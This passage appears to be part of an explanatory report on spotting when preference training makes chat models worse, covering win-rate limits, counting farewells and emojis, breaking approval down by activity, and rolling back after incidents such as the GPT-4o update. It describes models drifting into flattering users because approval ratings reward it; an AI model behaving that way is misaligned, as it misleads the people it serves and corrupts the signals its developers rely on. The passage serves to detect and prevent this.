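An unusually high win rate is a reason to investigate even if every measure agrees. Meta's limit of 65% suits its own reward model and the size of its updates. Other developers would have to find their own limits by comparing past versions' win rates with how well those versions performed in use.

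Some signs that a model is getting worse are visible in the text of its responses. In Meta's projects, these were farewells, emojis and fewer follow-up questions, which a simple program can count. Nie and colleagues also compare how often such features appear in preferred and rejected responses, which can reveal a bias before training amplifies it. A sudden change in these counts doesn't prove there is a problem, but someone should read the conversations to find out why it happened.

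Developers should also break the results down by activity. If approval rises mainly in companionship and relationship advice, as it did with hearts, it may reflect flattery rather than better answers. A random sample of conversations can miss harm to a small group. If 2% go badly, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. It is better to also read highly rated conversations about personal problems, and to test the model with users who seem dependent or easily led.

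When a developer adds a new reward, it should try several weights, starting with a low one, and test the complete combination it plans to release. It should decide in advance how much helpfulness or safety it will accept losing, because rejecting a version is harder after seeing good approval figures. Expert testers also need the power to delay a launch even when those figures are good, since the GPT-4o update showed that testers can notice problems that approval figures don't reflect.

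If the problem appears only after release, the developer should restore the previous version first. Training on more ratings is unlikely to fix the problem, because users may have been rewarding the behaviour all along.
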